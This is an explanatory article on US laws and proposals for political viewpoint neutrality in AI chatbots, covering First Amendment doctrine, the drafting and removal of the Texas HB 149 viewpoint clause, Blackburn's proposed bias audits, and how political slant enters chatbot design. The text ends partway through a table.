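# Political viewpoint neutrality requirements for AI chatbots

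## What viewpoint discrimination means and how a chatbot acquires a political slant

Political viewpoint neutrality requirements for AI chatbots are laws, purchasing conditions and agency policies that aim to stop chatbots from favoring one political side. A chatbot is a program that replies to what a user types, using a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. In 2025 the first draft of a Texas bill on AI, HB 149, would have banned "political viewpoint discrimination" by AI systems. That July, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the models that federal agencies buy. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on AI companies that put ideological aims ahead of accuracy. Public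 Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed comments urging the FTC to withdraw the proposal, which they trace to a second presidential order, from December 2025.

The vocabulary of these measures comes from US free-speech law, where "viewpoint discrimination" has a fairly settled meaning: government officials treating private speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. The term needs adapting before it can apply to chatbots, because a chatbot company is not a government and a chatbot's answer is not a citizen's speech subject to official approval.

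### Restricting a subject and restricting an opinion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts applying it distinguish laws that restrict speech on a subject from laws that restrict an opinion on that subject. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Viewpoint Discrimination* illustrates the difference with the Iraq War. An ordinance against all speech about the war would be content-based, while an ordinance against only speech criticizing the war would be viewpoint-based, because the war's supporters could still speak.

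Both kinds of law are hard to defend in court, especially viewpoint-based ones. A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that it is the least restrictive way of advancing a compelling interest. Governments rarely meet this test, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Free Speech* (2023), a briefing for lawmakers. The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down viewpoint-based laws without applying the test at all.

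The newest major case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado allowed licensed counselors to support a minor's gay or transgender identity in therapy but forbade them to try to change it. The Court held, eight to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint when applied to a counselor who only talks with clients, and it sent the case back for stricter review. Justice Kagan wrote in a concurrence that the First Amendment would apply in the same way to a law that barred affirming therapy and allowed therapy aimed at change. She thought the question would be harder for a law that restricted a subject without favoring a viewpoint. She noted that courts have often reviewed such laws less strictly when they saw no real risk that officials were suppressing ideas.

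A rule that appears to restrict a subject can in practice restrict an opinion. *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the case that later courts quote most on this point, concerned such a rule. The university charged each full-time student a mandatory fee of $14 a semester to pay the outside bills of student groups. In the 1990–1991 academic year, 118 groups received funding, 15 of them as news, opinion or other media groups. Ronald Rosenberger and other undergraduates had started a newspaper, *Wide Awake*, that wrote about campus and personal life from a Christian perspective. They asked the fund to pay their printer $5,862. The student council refused because the university's guidelines excluded any "religious activity", which included any activity that mainly promoted or expressed a belief about a god or an "ultimate reality". These details come from the opinion, which the Student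 Press Law Center reprints in shortened form.

The university argued that it had excluded a subject, religion, and had taken no position on any opinion. Five of the nine justices disagreed. *Wide Awake*'s first issue carried articles on racism, crisis pregnancy and stress, and the fund would have paid for any other student paper to cover those subjects. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that *Wide Awake* was denied the money because of the standpoint from which it covered them. He also conceded that the distinction between content and viewpoint "is not a precise one", and the fact that four justices dissented supports that.

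The dissenters argued that the guidelines favored neither side because they shut out a whole class of views, atheist as well as religious. In the excerpt that Gillman, Graber and Whittington print in *American Constitutionalism*, Kennedy replied that this wrongly assumes "all debate is bipolar". If the topic is racism, he wrote, shutting out several views is as offensive as shutting out one, and a debate with several silenced voices is "skewed in multiple ways". On Kennedy's reasoning, a chatbot rule could treat left and right alike, which is a popular idea of political neutrality, and still discriminate, for example by leaving room only for views near the center.

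A large exception covers the government's own speech. A public university may decide what its professors teach, and Texas could refuse to issue license plates bearing the Confederate flag, because in both cases the government is the speaker. *Wide Awake* fell outside the exception because the university had required every group it funded to declare itself independent. The exception also gives a government more freedom when it chooses a chatbot for its own offices than when it regulates the chatbots everyone else uses.

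### The same refusal from a city and from a company

A public body is a party to each of these cases. The First Amendment restricts state action, meaning conduct by government, and generally does not restrict private companies. Two disputes over a refusal to carry someone's message show how important this distinction is.

Boston used to let private groups raise flags on a pole in front of its City Hall. Over 12 years the city approved 284 requests and rejected one, from Camp Constitution, which wanted to fly a Christian flag, according to Annenberg Classroom's *High Court Rules Against Boston On Christian Flag* (2022). The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the city. Boston had never paid attention to what the flags expressed, so it could not claim them as its own speech. The syllabus in Justia's *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022) calls rejecting the flag for its religious viewpoint "impermissible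 viewpoint discrimination".

PragerU, which produces conservative educational videos, brought a similar complaint against YouTube. According to Justia's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), YouTube had tagged several dozen PragerU videos for Restricted Mode, an optional setting that screens out potentially mature material. PragerU argued that the First Amendment should apply to YouTube because so much public debate takes place there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found in *Prager University v. Google LLC* that YouTube "remains a private forum" despite having more than 1.3 billion users. The judges relied on a Supreme Court decision from the year before, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck*. The justices held that a private corporation running Manhattan's public access television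 channels was not a state actor, even though a filmmaker accused it of refusing to air a documentary because of its viewpoint.

PragerU therefore had no First Amendment claim, whether or not it was right about YouTube's motives. Likewise, a company does not violate the First Amendment by training its chatbot to joke about one party's politicians and decline jokes about the other's. Anyone who wants to make that conduct unlawful has to pass a statute or extend an existing one to cover it. But passing and enforcing a statute is state action, so the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can do.

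### Where slant enters a chatbot

A chatbot has a political slant if its answers tend to favor one side, whether or not anyone intended it. The slant can enter in at least six places, and the first two are basic parts of how companies build the model.

**Training text.** Developers first train the model to predict each next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. This teaches it how people write. In their comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that "accuracy" at this stage means only how closely the model matches the probabilities of the language in its training text. A model can match them perfectly and still be wrong about the world. If most of the available writing on a policy is favorable, the model will more readily produce favorable sentences about it. People who write a lot in public also influence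 the model more than people who don't.

**Human ratings.** After this first stage, a model may not answer the question or stop when it should. Developers fix this in post-training, the stage in which they shape how the model answers. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. If raters find one side's arguments slightly more reasonable, or its phrasing slightly more polite, the chatbot learns that preference too. Hiring a balanced panel does not fully solve this. The three groups quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2026 that even a demographically representative panel is likely to reproduce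 "the prevailing norms, assumptions, and biases" of its society at the time.

**Written behavior rules.** Several developers also write documents on how their models should behave and use them in post-training, for instance by having another model grade answers against the rules. Under a typical rule on politics, the model should present several perspectives on contested questions and state the facts plainly on others. Somebody has to decide which questions are contested, and people on opposite sides of climate policy or election security disagree about that.

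The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary sentences, that the model receives before the user's message. A developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. The deployer, a customer of the developer that offers the model in its own product, can usually add instructions. The same model may therefore lean differently in two apps, with the developer responsible for one set of instructions and the deployer for the other.

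Many chatbot products use filters, which are separate programs that check a user's request or the model's draft answer and block it if it falls in a forbidden category, such as hate speech or election misinformation. A filter estimates how likely a text is to belong to the category. If the words one political side ordinarily uses about immigration, for example, resemble the hate speech the filter was trained on, it will block more of that side's requests, including harmless ones.

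**Web sources.** When a chatbot searches the web before answering, it summarizes the pages its search tool returns, and the ranking of those pages shapes the answer. Its sources exclude publishers that block AI companies' software from reading their sites, whatever the publishers' politics.

Whether a slant breaks a rule often depends on intent, so it helps to distinguish what people decide at each stage from what can result without anyone deciding it.

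| Stage | Deliberate choice | Possible by-product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | Which sources to collect and which to discard | The balance of opinion in what remains |
| Human ratings | Whom to hire and what to tell them | The raters' own sense of what is reasonable |
| Written behavior rules | The rules themselves | Effects on topics the writers never considered |
| System prompt | Every word of it | Shifts in answers to unrelated questions |
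| Filters | Which categories to block, and how cautiously | More false alarms for one side's vocabulary |
| Web sources | The search tool, licensed publishers, excluded sites | The lean of whatever ranks highly that day |

The clearest example of a deliberate choice is the system prompt, whereas the balance of opinion in the training text is usually a by-product. Most other sources of slant are a mix of the two. A developer may also measure a slant that nobody planned, decide that fixing it is not worth the trouble, and release the model anyway. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether that counts as intent.

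The three groups go further and argue that every stage reflects subjective design choices, so there is no "unaltered" model that a regulator could order a company to restore. They are advocates with a stake in that conclusion, but they describe the process in the standard way, and I think they are right that no such model exists. Companies don't necessarily choose every slant their models have, however. Hiring raters who write good English, for example, is a design choice but not a choice of political party. The FTC's proposal, as the groups quote it, concerns developers who steer outputs toward "unexpected objectives". That wording describes an instruction in a system prompt far better than it describes the combined preferences of a few thousand raters.

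An outsider who sees only a chatbot's answers will struggle to tell what caused a political slant. Suppose a chatbot writes a warm poem about one party's candidate and declines to write one about the other's. The cause could be an instruction, a filter that reacts to the second candidate's name, raters who disliked warm poems about that candidate, or training text full of hostile material about them. To find out, an investigator would need the company's records, or at least the ability to rerun the request with one component switched off.

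### The model for the AI clauses: Texas's HB 20

Four years before HB 149, Texas lawmakers tried to write a viewpoint rule for private technology companies. That bill, HB 20 (*Relating to censorship of or certain other interference with digital expression*), won final passage in September 2021 and applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly active users in the United States. The companies' trade groups soon challenged it in the litigation that became *Moody v. NetChoice*.

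It was meant to close the legal gap that PragerU had encountered. In the statement of intent that opens the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021), the sponsors called social media sites "the modern public square". They wrote that speech there is largely safe from government censorship, but that users need protection from "speech selection by social media companies" because nearly everyone uses the same few privately owned sites. The legislature supported this with a finding that the largest platforms are common carriers, the legal category for businesses such as telephone companies, which must serve everyone on equal terms.

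The central provision forbids a platform to "censor" a user, a user's expression, or a user's ability to receive others' expression, on the basis of viewpoint. It covers views the user expressed elsewhere, and it also bars censoring people for being in Texas. The act's definition of "censor" includes blocking, banning, removing, deplatforming, demonetizing, de-boosting and restricting. It also includes any denial of "equal access or visibility" and, as a catch-all, any other way of discriminating against expression. De-boosting means showing a post to fewer people, so a platform can break the rule without deleting anything.

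The legislators borrowed the distinction between subject and opinion from constitutional law and applied it to companies. The sponsors accepted that platforms need to moderate violent or overtly sexual posts. What a platform may not do is remove a post for the side it takes. The act also lists material that a platform may censor regardless of viewpoint:

- expression that federal law specifically authorizes it to censor
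- material that groups working against child sexual exploitation, or protecting abuse survivors from harassment, have referred to it
- direct incitement to crime, and specific threats of violence against people because of traits such as race, religion or sex
- expression that is already unlawful

A user who proves a violation can obtain a court order and attorney's fees, though the act provides no damages. The state attorney general can also sue. Other parts of HB 20 require platforms to disclose how they moderate and rank content, publish an enforcement report twice a year, and decide most appeals over removed posts within 14 days, not counting weekends.

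All of this protects what users have already said. A judge can read a removed post and ask whether the platform would have removed it if its author had held the opposite view. The platform can always comply safely by leaving up posts from both sides and ranking them by the same formula.

A chatbot offers neither. The user types a request, and the company's model composes a new reply. HB 20 would not cover most chatbots in any case, since its definition of a platform requires that users communicate with other users, mainly to post information, comments, messages or images. The definition also excludes services whose content is mainly "not user generated but is preselected by the provider". A chatbot's answers are not user generated, although "preselected" doesn't quite describe text composed on the spot.

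The difficulty would remain if Texas added the word "chatbot" to the definition, because the company has no user posts to leave up. To answer at all, its model has to select facts, order them and choose a tone, and each of those steps can favor a side. "Equal visibility" is harder to picture for replies to two different questions than for two posts in a feed. An outright refusal comes closest to the blocking that HB 20 describes. But if one user asks for an essay against gun control and gets a weak one, while another asks for the opposite essay and gets a good one, the platform has not removed or hidden anyone's post. Only the catch-all about discriminating against expression comes close to covering that complaint, and the expression here is the company's own.

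## The Texas clause and how it was removed

The ban on "political viewpoint discrimination" stayed in HB 149 for less than six weeks. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, introduced the bill in March 2025. A House committee reworded the viewpoint section in April, and the full House deleted it before the Senate received the bill on April 24. The act that took effect on January 1, 2026, has a short section on constitutional rights in its place.

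People looking up the Texas rule can easily find a version that never became law. The Texas Civil Justice League's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, for example, describes a ban, approved by the House committee, on AI systems that intentionally limit the expression of political viewpoints.

### HB 1709, the bill before the clause

Capriglione's first AI bill had no viewpoint rule. He filed it in December 2024 as HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a title that HB 149 later reused. It dealt mainly with "high-risk" systems, meaning those that are a substantial factor in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or parole. The bill required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning discrimination that existing law already prohibits. Deployers also had to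 complete an impact assessment every year. It exempted small businesses.

In HB 1709, Section 551.056 banned systems that could produce child sexual abuse images or unlawful deepfakes. The viewpoint ban later took that section number. The closest HB 1709 came to a viewpoint provision was directing a proposed state AI council to investigate technology companies' influence and look for tools "designed to censor competitors or users", but the bill attached no ban to that investigation.

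One provision of HB 1709 instead favored companies with restrictive content policies. Its list of technologies outside the high-risk category included software that only answers questions in ordinary language, provided that the software had a use policy against "generating content that is discriminatory or harmful". The exclusion had little effect, because it lapsed whenever the software played a substantial part in an important decision, and software that played no such part was not high-risk anyway. Three months later, Capriglione proposed a rule under which a company might have had to defend the same kind of content policy to the attorney general.

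### The wording of the ban

HB 149 as introduced dropped the high-risk category, the impact assessments and the exemption for small businesses. The remaining text was mostly a list of prohibited uses. The bill applied to any machine-learning system for tasks such as language processing and "content generation", so it covered chatbots.

Section 551.001(13) defined the new offense, political viewpoint discrimination, as an "intentional limitation" on someone's ability "to express or receive the expression of another person", if the limitation was "based solely on" the person's political beliefs, opinions or affiliation. Unlike the constitutional concept, the Texas definition applied to private companies as well as to government.

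Section 551.056 used the definition in the first of two bans. Subsection (a) barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally results in" such discrimination. It also banned systems that otherwise intentionally infringe on a person's freedom of association or ability to express beliefs freely.

Subsection (b) covered any "interactive computer service". According to the House committee's bill analysis, the term comes from a chapter of Texas law on software that blocks or screens Internet material. Such a service could not use AI to "block, ban, remove, de-platform, demonetize, debank, de-boost, restrict" or otherwise treat a user worse because of the user's political speech. It also could not alter a user's post to censor it. The verbs match those in HB 20, the 2021 social media law, in the same order, except for the addition of "debank", which means to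 deny someone banking services.

Three complaints show what this wording could and could not reach:

- **The refused speech.** A user asks a chatbot for a campaign speech for one party's candidate. The chatbot declines, although it writes speeches for the other party's candidate.
- **The deleted post.** An AI filter on a social network removes a user's post about immigration.
- **The one-sided answer.** A user asks a chatbot how tariffs work. The chatbot explains, then volunteers an argument for one party's trade policy.

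#### "Intentional limitation"

The bill did not define intent. A system prompt instruction to refuse to write speeches for one candidate would clearly be intentional. If the model learned to refuse from human raters' preferences, probably nobody intended it. The hard case is a company that knew about the slant and released the model anyway. A court could have excused that company by reading "intentional" to require purpose, but not if it decided that knowledge was enough.

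The drafters had partly dealt with the problem for discrimination by race or sex. Section 551.058, which covered protected classes, provided that "disparate impact", a rule's heavier effect on one group, was not enough by itself to prove intent. The viewpoint section had no equivalent. NetChoice, one of the trade groups that had challenged HB 20, opposed the bill before the House committee and complained that its definition of intent was unclear. The complaint seems fair, at least for the viewpoint section.

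The word "limitation" is harder to apply to chatbots. Deleting a post limits its author's ability to speak on that network, but a user whose campaign speech a chatbot refuses to write has lost only some help and can still write and deliver the speech. Some judges might consider that loss enough, since the students in *Rosenberger* had lost only the money for their printer. But that case involved a public university distributing a fund, and the First Amendment does not depend on whether anyone's "ability" to speak has been reduced.

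The tariff answer contains more than the user asked for, and the user can still disagree with it or read something else, so it is hard to see what the answer limits.

#### "To express or receive the expression of another person"

A grammatical error in this phrase changes its meaning. Read strictly, "the expression of another person" is the object of both verbs, so the Texas definition would protect someone who repeats another person's words but not someone who speaks for themselves. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, and the committee later corrected the wording.

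On the sensible reading, the phrase fits a social network well, where one person posts and others read. Deleting the immigration post limits the author's ability to express an opinion and the followers' ability to receive it.

A conversation with a chatbot usually includes only one human. For the "receive" half to apply, the chatbot's answer would have to be the expression of another person, and the only plausible candidate is the company. The bill's wording could support that reading, because it defined a developer as "a person doing business in this state". But the reading has a strange result, because the company would break the law by withholding its own expression from the user. Courts are unlikely to find a duty to speak in a clause against silencing other people unless the legislature writes one plainly.

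A complaint about one-sided answers is stronger when the chatbot searches the web and deliberately skips publishers on one political side, because it then keeps real people's expression from the user. The user can still open those publishers' sites, but the complaint at least involves a speaker, a listener and a chatbot between them.

#### "Based solely on"

A platform accused of deleting the immigration post for its opinion would answer that it was enforcing a rule against hate speech. If that rule played any part in the decision, politics was not the sole basis. The word "solely" would therefore have protected most companies that could show they had applied a written content policy.

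The words that follow "solely" are a bigger obstacle for complaints about chatbots. The limitation had to be based on "the person's" beliefs, opinions or affiliation, whereas a chatbot normally responds to the request. A chatbot that refuses to write the campaign speech would refuse it for a supporter of the candidate, a student preparing for a debate and a member of the opponent's staff who wanted to practice against it. A court could infer the user's beliefs from the request, but the inference would be wrong for two of these three users.

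A chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted account of tariffs does not meet this part of the definition, because it treats Republican and Democratic users alike. The Texas definition depends on treating a person worse for that person's politics, so it would not have covered a general political slant in a chatbot's answers. It could have covered a chatbot that adjusted its answers to each user's politics, for instance by withholding some facts from people who had mentioned their party.

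The Texas definition is also ambiguous about whose politics count. It mentions "a person", then "another person", then "the person's" beliefs. Suppose a network hides a senator's posts from every reader because of the senator's beliefs. If "the person" means the reader, only the senator has a complaint, because the readers didn't lose access over their own beliefs.

#### The two broader provisions

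The catch-all in subsection (a) avoided some of these problems because it did not contain the word "solely" and covered all beliefs and opinions, political or not. The user whose speech the chatbot refused would have had a better argument under it, but would still have had to explain how a refusal to help infringes on anyone's ability to speak freely.

Subsection (b) was broader still, because it required neither intent nor a sole basis. A filter that often mistook one side's ordinary vocabulary for hate speech might have violated it even if nobody at the company knew. It is less certain that the subsection applied to a stand-alone chatbot. The chatbot would have had to count as an interactive computer service, and a court would have had to accept that typing a request is "political speech" and that declining it discriminates against the user. A claim would have been much easier to make against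 a company that closed a user's account over political prompts.

| Provision | The refused speech | The deleted post | The one-sided answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Texas definition, through subsection (a) | Poor fit: the chatbot reacts to the request, whoever makes it | Good fit, unless the platform can point to another reason | No fit, unless the answer varies with the user's politics |
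| Catch-all in subsection (a) | Arguable | Good fit if intentional | No fit: the user can still say anything |
| Subsection (b) on online services | Arguable, if a chatbot counts as such a service | Very good fit, even without intent | Poor fit: the answer does not punish the user's speech |

NetChoice told the committee that the bill was an attempt to "re-litigate viewpoint-based content moderation" in the manner of HB 20. NetChoice's lawsuit gave it an interest in describing the bill this way, but the bill's wording supports the description. The drafters had extended a rule about posts to all AI systems without changing its subject.

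### Exemptions, fines and sixty days to fix the problem

Section 551.056 did not apply to speech that:

- is illegal under state or federal law
- is a credible threat of violence or an incitement to imminent lawless action
- contains obscene material, as the Texas Penal Code defines it
- contains an unlawful deepfake video or image
- violates intellectual property rights

The exemptions mostly cover speech that governments may already punish. None applies to lawful material that companies commonly restrict, such as slurs, harassment short of a threat, or false claims about voting.

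Two rules of interpretation could have narrowed the ban much further. One required courts to read the viewpoint section consistently with the Constitution and with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from most lawsuits over users' posts and over many decisions to remove them. The other, section 551.151, provided that nothing in the chapter could impose a requirement that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of any person", and it named free speech as one of those rights. If a court held that choosing a chatbot's answers is the company's own speech, section 551.151 alone might have stopped the state from applying the ban to those answers.

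The attorney general would have enforced the act and run a web page for complaints. After receiving a complaint, the office could have demanded information from the company, including a summary of the training data, a description of the system's outputs, the metrics used to evaluate the system and its known limitations. This power could have mattered more than the fines, because an outsider can rarely tell what causes a slant from a chatbot's answers alone.

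Before suing, the attorney general had to notify the company in writing and wait 60 days, twice as long as under HB 1709. The company could end the matter within that time by fixing the violation and sending a written statement with supporting documents. It also had to notify the AI council and, where feasible, the consumer, and to change its internal policies if necessary. A company that did not do this faced fines of:

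- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that it could have fixed
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that was impossible to fix
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that it continued the violation

A year of fines at the highest daily rate would have totaled $14.6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The total for fines charged per violation is harder to estimate because the bill did not define what counted as one violation. If a chatbot gave the same unlawful refusal to a million users, that might have counted as one violation or a million, so the minimum fine could have been $10,000 or $10 billion.

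Some causes of slant would have been easier to fix within the 60-day period than others. A company can quickly delete a line from a system prompt, but correcting a preference that the model learned from human ratings takes another round of training and testing, and may change answers on other subjects. A written instruction is also the best evidence of intent an investigator could find. The violations that were easiest to prove would therefore have been the easiest to fix without paying a penalty, and a company with a biased system prompt could have waited for the letter before changing it.

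### How the House rewrote the clause and then deleted it

Like the industry, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2025) objected, testifying in April that section 551.056 tried to "treat political viewpoint as a protected class", which it called an expansion of discrimination law. The group also noted the tension with section 551.058, under which unequal effects alone did not prove discrimination against the traditional protected classes.

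The House committee's substitute, dated April 10, kept the viewpoint ban as section 552.055 but removed the separate definition and put its content directly into the ban. A person could not develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent for" the system to limit someone's ability "to express beliefs or opinions" or to receive another individual's, based solely on the individual's politics. This fixed the grammar and made clear that the intent had to concern what the system would do. The problems with applying the ban to chatbots remained. It still required a limit on someone's ability to express or receive opinions, and politics still had to be the sole basis for that limit. Where the limit was on receiving opinions, they still had to come from a speaker other than the user.

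The committee's rewrite of subsection (b) introduced a new mistake. The original prohibited blocking or restricting users because of their political speech. The committee's version dropped the reference to political speech from that clause. It said a person could not use AI on an interactive computer service to intentionally "block, ban, remove, deplatform, demonetize, debank, de-boost, restrict, or otherwise limit an individual", which, read literally, prohibited a website from using AI to ban a spammer.

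A sixth exemption, for speech that "violates a developer's or deployer's publicly available terms of service", allowed the spam filter but also nearly canceled the ban. Companies write their own terms of service, and the exemption did not require those terms to be politically neutral. An AI company could have lawfully refused to write campaign speeches if its published terms prohibited them. Read literally, the exemption even allowed terms against praising one party, although a judge might have resisted that reading. The committee's version was therefore closer to a disclosure rule than to a neutrality rule, because a company could restrict political speech as long as it had announced the restriction in its terms.

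The committee also gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce the chapter, apart from a limited role for licensing agencies, and barred private lawsuits, which HB 20 allows users to bring.

Soon afterward the House adopted a floor amendment that replaced the whole section with a single sentence. The new sentence prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the sole intent" that it "infringe, restrict, or otherwise impair" an individual's rights under the US Constitution. The heading changed from "Political viewpoint discrimination" to "Constitutional protection".

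The amendment has no explanatory note. One likely reason for it is the objections from NetChoice and Americans for Prosperity. Another is that the Supreme Court had ruled on HB 20 the previous summer, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in terms unfavorable to Texas, so a similar rule for AI would have invited a similar lawsuit.

The viewpoint ban did not return in the Senate, where Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, sponsored the bill (The Texas Tribune, *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*, 2025). The Senate committee's version, which passed 11 to 0 on May 21, kept the House's sentence unchanged. Before final passage, the legislature added a second sentence that narrowed the section further. The bill became law on June 22 (BillSponsor, *Texas House Bill 149*). In his signing message, published by the Office of the Texas Governor, the governor focused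 on a different threat to the act, a federal budget bill that, as then drafted, would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

### What section 552.055 now prohibits

The House's sentence became section 552.055(a) of the enacted law. Subsection (b), the late addition, provides that the section is "remedial in purpose" and may not be read "to create or expand any right guaranteed by the United States Constitution".

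A private chatbot's political behavior will almost never violate this section, mainly because of the rights the section refers to. The First Amendment restrains government, so a user has no constitutional right to a campaign speech or a balanced explanation of tariffs from a private company's model. A company that withholds either has not impaired such a right, and neither has a private network that deletes a post. The complaint that best fitted the introduced bill therefore fails under the enacted one as well.

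An attorney general who wanted to use the section against a private company could argue that "impair" is a looser word than "violate", and that a company impairs people's freedom of speech in practice when it silences them, even though the Constitution does not forbid it to do so. Courts traditionally read "remedial" laws generously, and section 551.003 calls for a broad reading of the whole subtitle. But subsection (b) rules out the most natural version of this argument, because the section cannot create a new or expanded constitutional right, and a right to be free from censorship by a private company would be one. Section 552.002 also carries over the rule against any reading that adversely affects free speech, and the company would claim free speech rights of its own.

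The intent requirement is a second barrier. The clause on constitutional rights requires "sole intent", a stricter standard than the legislature used elsewhere in the same chapter. There it banned systems that "intentionally" aim to encourage self-harm, and systems built "with the intent to" discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A company builds a chatbot to answer questions and earn money, so even if it also planned to disadvantage one party, that would not be its only purpose.

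The law could still apply in some cases. For example, a city might hire a contractor to build a program whose only function is to find residents who criticize the mayor on the city's official page and delete their comments. The residents have First Amendment rights against the city, and the program exists to violate those rights. The contractor might still argue that it intended only to fulfill a contract, while the city might have to rely on less convenient arguments. A few constitutional rights, most notably the ban on slavery, also apply against private people, but they have little to do with political slant.

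The enacted definition of a protected class covers characteristics and beliefs that civil rights law already protects. It names race, color, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability, but not political opinion, so the section on protected classes does not replace the removed clause.

The legislature kept most of the enforcement terms: the 60-day cure period, all three levels of fines, the attorney general's power to demand information, and the bar on private lawsuits. A company that cures a violation no longer has to notify the AI council or the consumer who complained. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state agency can also suspend or revoke the license of a person it regulates, or fine that person up to $100,000.

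Some defenses carried over from the committee's version would have mattered a great deal if the viewpoint ban had survived. A defendant is not liable if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way, so a developer would usually have escaped responsibility for a deployer's biased system prompt. A defendant is also not liable if it discovered the violation through testing, including tests in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. This defense encourages companies to look for problems, and it would have let a company measure its chatbot's slant without creating evidence that the state could use to fine it. It would also have protected a developer that found a slant and decided to leave it, because the defense as written does not mention repair.

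### From prohibition to audit: Senator Blackburn's draft

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published the next major proposal, a discussion draft of a general AI law called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Title VIII of the 291-page draft takes a different approach and would require audits for political bias.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), every provider of a high-risk AI system would have to commission an annual independent audit to detect viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation. Large AI companies and federal agencies would also have to give their staff annual ethics training. The draft's full text puts these duties under the heading "Bias mitigation and equity".

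In a December 2025 outline, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office proposed evaluations to prevent discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". Americans for Prosperity had objected in Texas to adding politics in this way to the list that begins with race and sex. In Fox Rothschild's account of her March draft, viewpoint and political affiliation are separate from protected characteristics.

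Auditing instead of banning avoids several of the Texas clause's difficulties. An auditor can look for a slant without proving that anyone intended it or that politics was the only cause. The auditor would also examine the system's behavior rather than an injury to one person's ability to speak, so a finding of bias could cover the tariff answer, which the Texas definition could not.

| Text | Who must comply | What the text prohibits or requires | Intent |
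| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HB 149 as introduced | Developers, deployers and online services | Limiting expression because of a person's politics | Required for AI systems generally, but not for the ban on online services |
| House committee substitute | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Much the same, with an exception for published terms of service | Required |
| Section 552.055 as enacted | Anyone who develops or deploys AI | Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Must be the sole intent |
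| Blackburn draft, Title VIII | Providers of high-risk systems | A yearly outside audit for political bias | Irrelevant to the duty to hold an audit |

Blackburn also meant to protect different people than the Texas clause did. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* states that Title VIII "combats the consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". The Texas definition protected people who speak and people who listen, but a conservative figure whom a chatbot describes unfairly may be neither, and may never have used the chatbot. Fox Rothschild describes the duty as covering any political affiliation, but the press release for the draft, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the audits under "Protecting Conservatives".

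It is less clear whether the audits would apply to ordinary chatbots. According to the CHRO Association's *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*, high-risk systems are those that pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or economic security. A program that ranks job applicants fits easily, and an audit could check whether it marks down people who have volunteered for a political party. A general-purpose chatbot fits only if political slant counts as a risk to someone's rights, or if people use the chatbot for decisions such as hiring.

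The draft defines "chatbot" well, which Texas never did. It covers services that produce "new expressive content or responses not fully predetermined by the developer", but not programs that can respond only on a narrow subject. That definition avoids the problem with the word "preselected" in HB 20. Blackburn uses the term in Title I, which would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. According to the summaries, the audit duty uses the high-risk category instead.

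Another part of the draft, Title XVI, would codify the 2025 presidential order on the models that federal agencies buy. It requires "ideological neutrality", which is stricter than requiring no intentional discrimination.

Two days after Blackburn published the draft, the White House asked Congress, among other recommendations, for a law to stop the federal government from coercing technology companies to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, as Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) explains. Such a law would restrict officials, as the First Amendment does, while Title VIII would put duties on companies. Congress could pass both, but an official who pressed a company to correct bias found in an audit might then have to show that the pressure was not itself partisan.

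Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Latham & Watkins wrote in late March, and the CHRO Association thought Congress was unlikely to pass any of the White House's program before the November 2026 elections. If a later Congress takes up Title VIII, it will have to decide what the auditors should measure. Blackburn's one-sentence summary of the title mentions discrimination based on political affiliation but gives no standard for equal treatment.

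## Five things neutrality could mean for a chatbot

Under Senator Blackburn's draft, auditors would have to look for political bias without a definition of an unbiased chatbot. People who want chatbots to be neutral may have any of five duties in mind:

- Equal service: the chatbot treats users of all politics alike. If a Republican and a Democrat type the same question, they get the same answer.
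- Equal help: mirror-image requests get equally good results. A speech for one candidate is as well written as a speech for the opponent.
- Equal weight: when a question divides people, the answer presents the main positions and gives each the same space and care.
- No opinion: the chatbot does not take a side of its own.
- Accuracy: the chatbot states facts correctly, whichever side they favor.

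An auditor has to compare at least two conversations to check equal service or equal help, but a single answer can reveal a breach of equal weight, no opinion or accuracy. The Texas definition came closest to equal service and did not cover the one-sided answer about tariffs. That answer satisfies equal service if everyone gets it, but fails equal weight.

### Six hard cases

The table applies each duty literally, before anyone adds exceptions for fringe or offensive views.

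| Case | Equal service | Equal help | Equal weight | No opinion | Accuracy |
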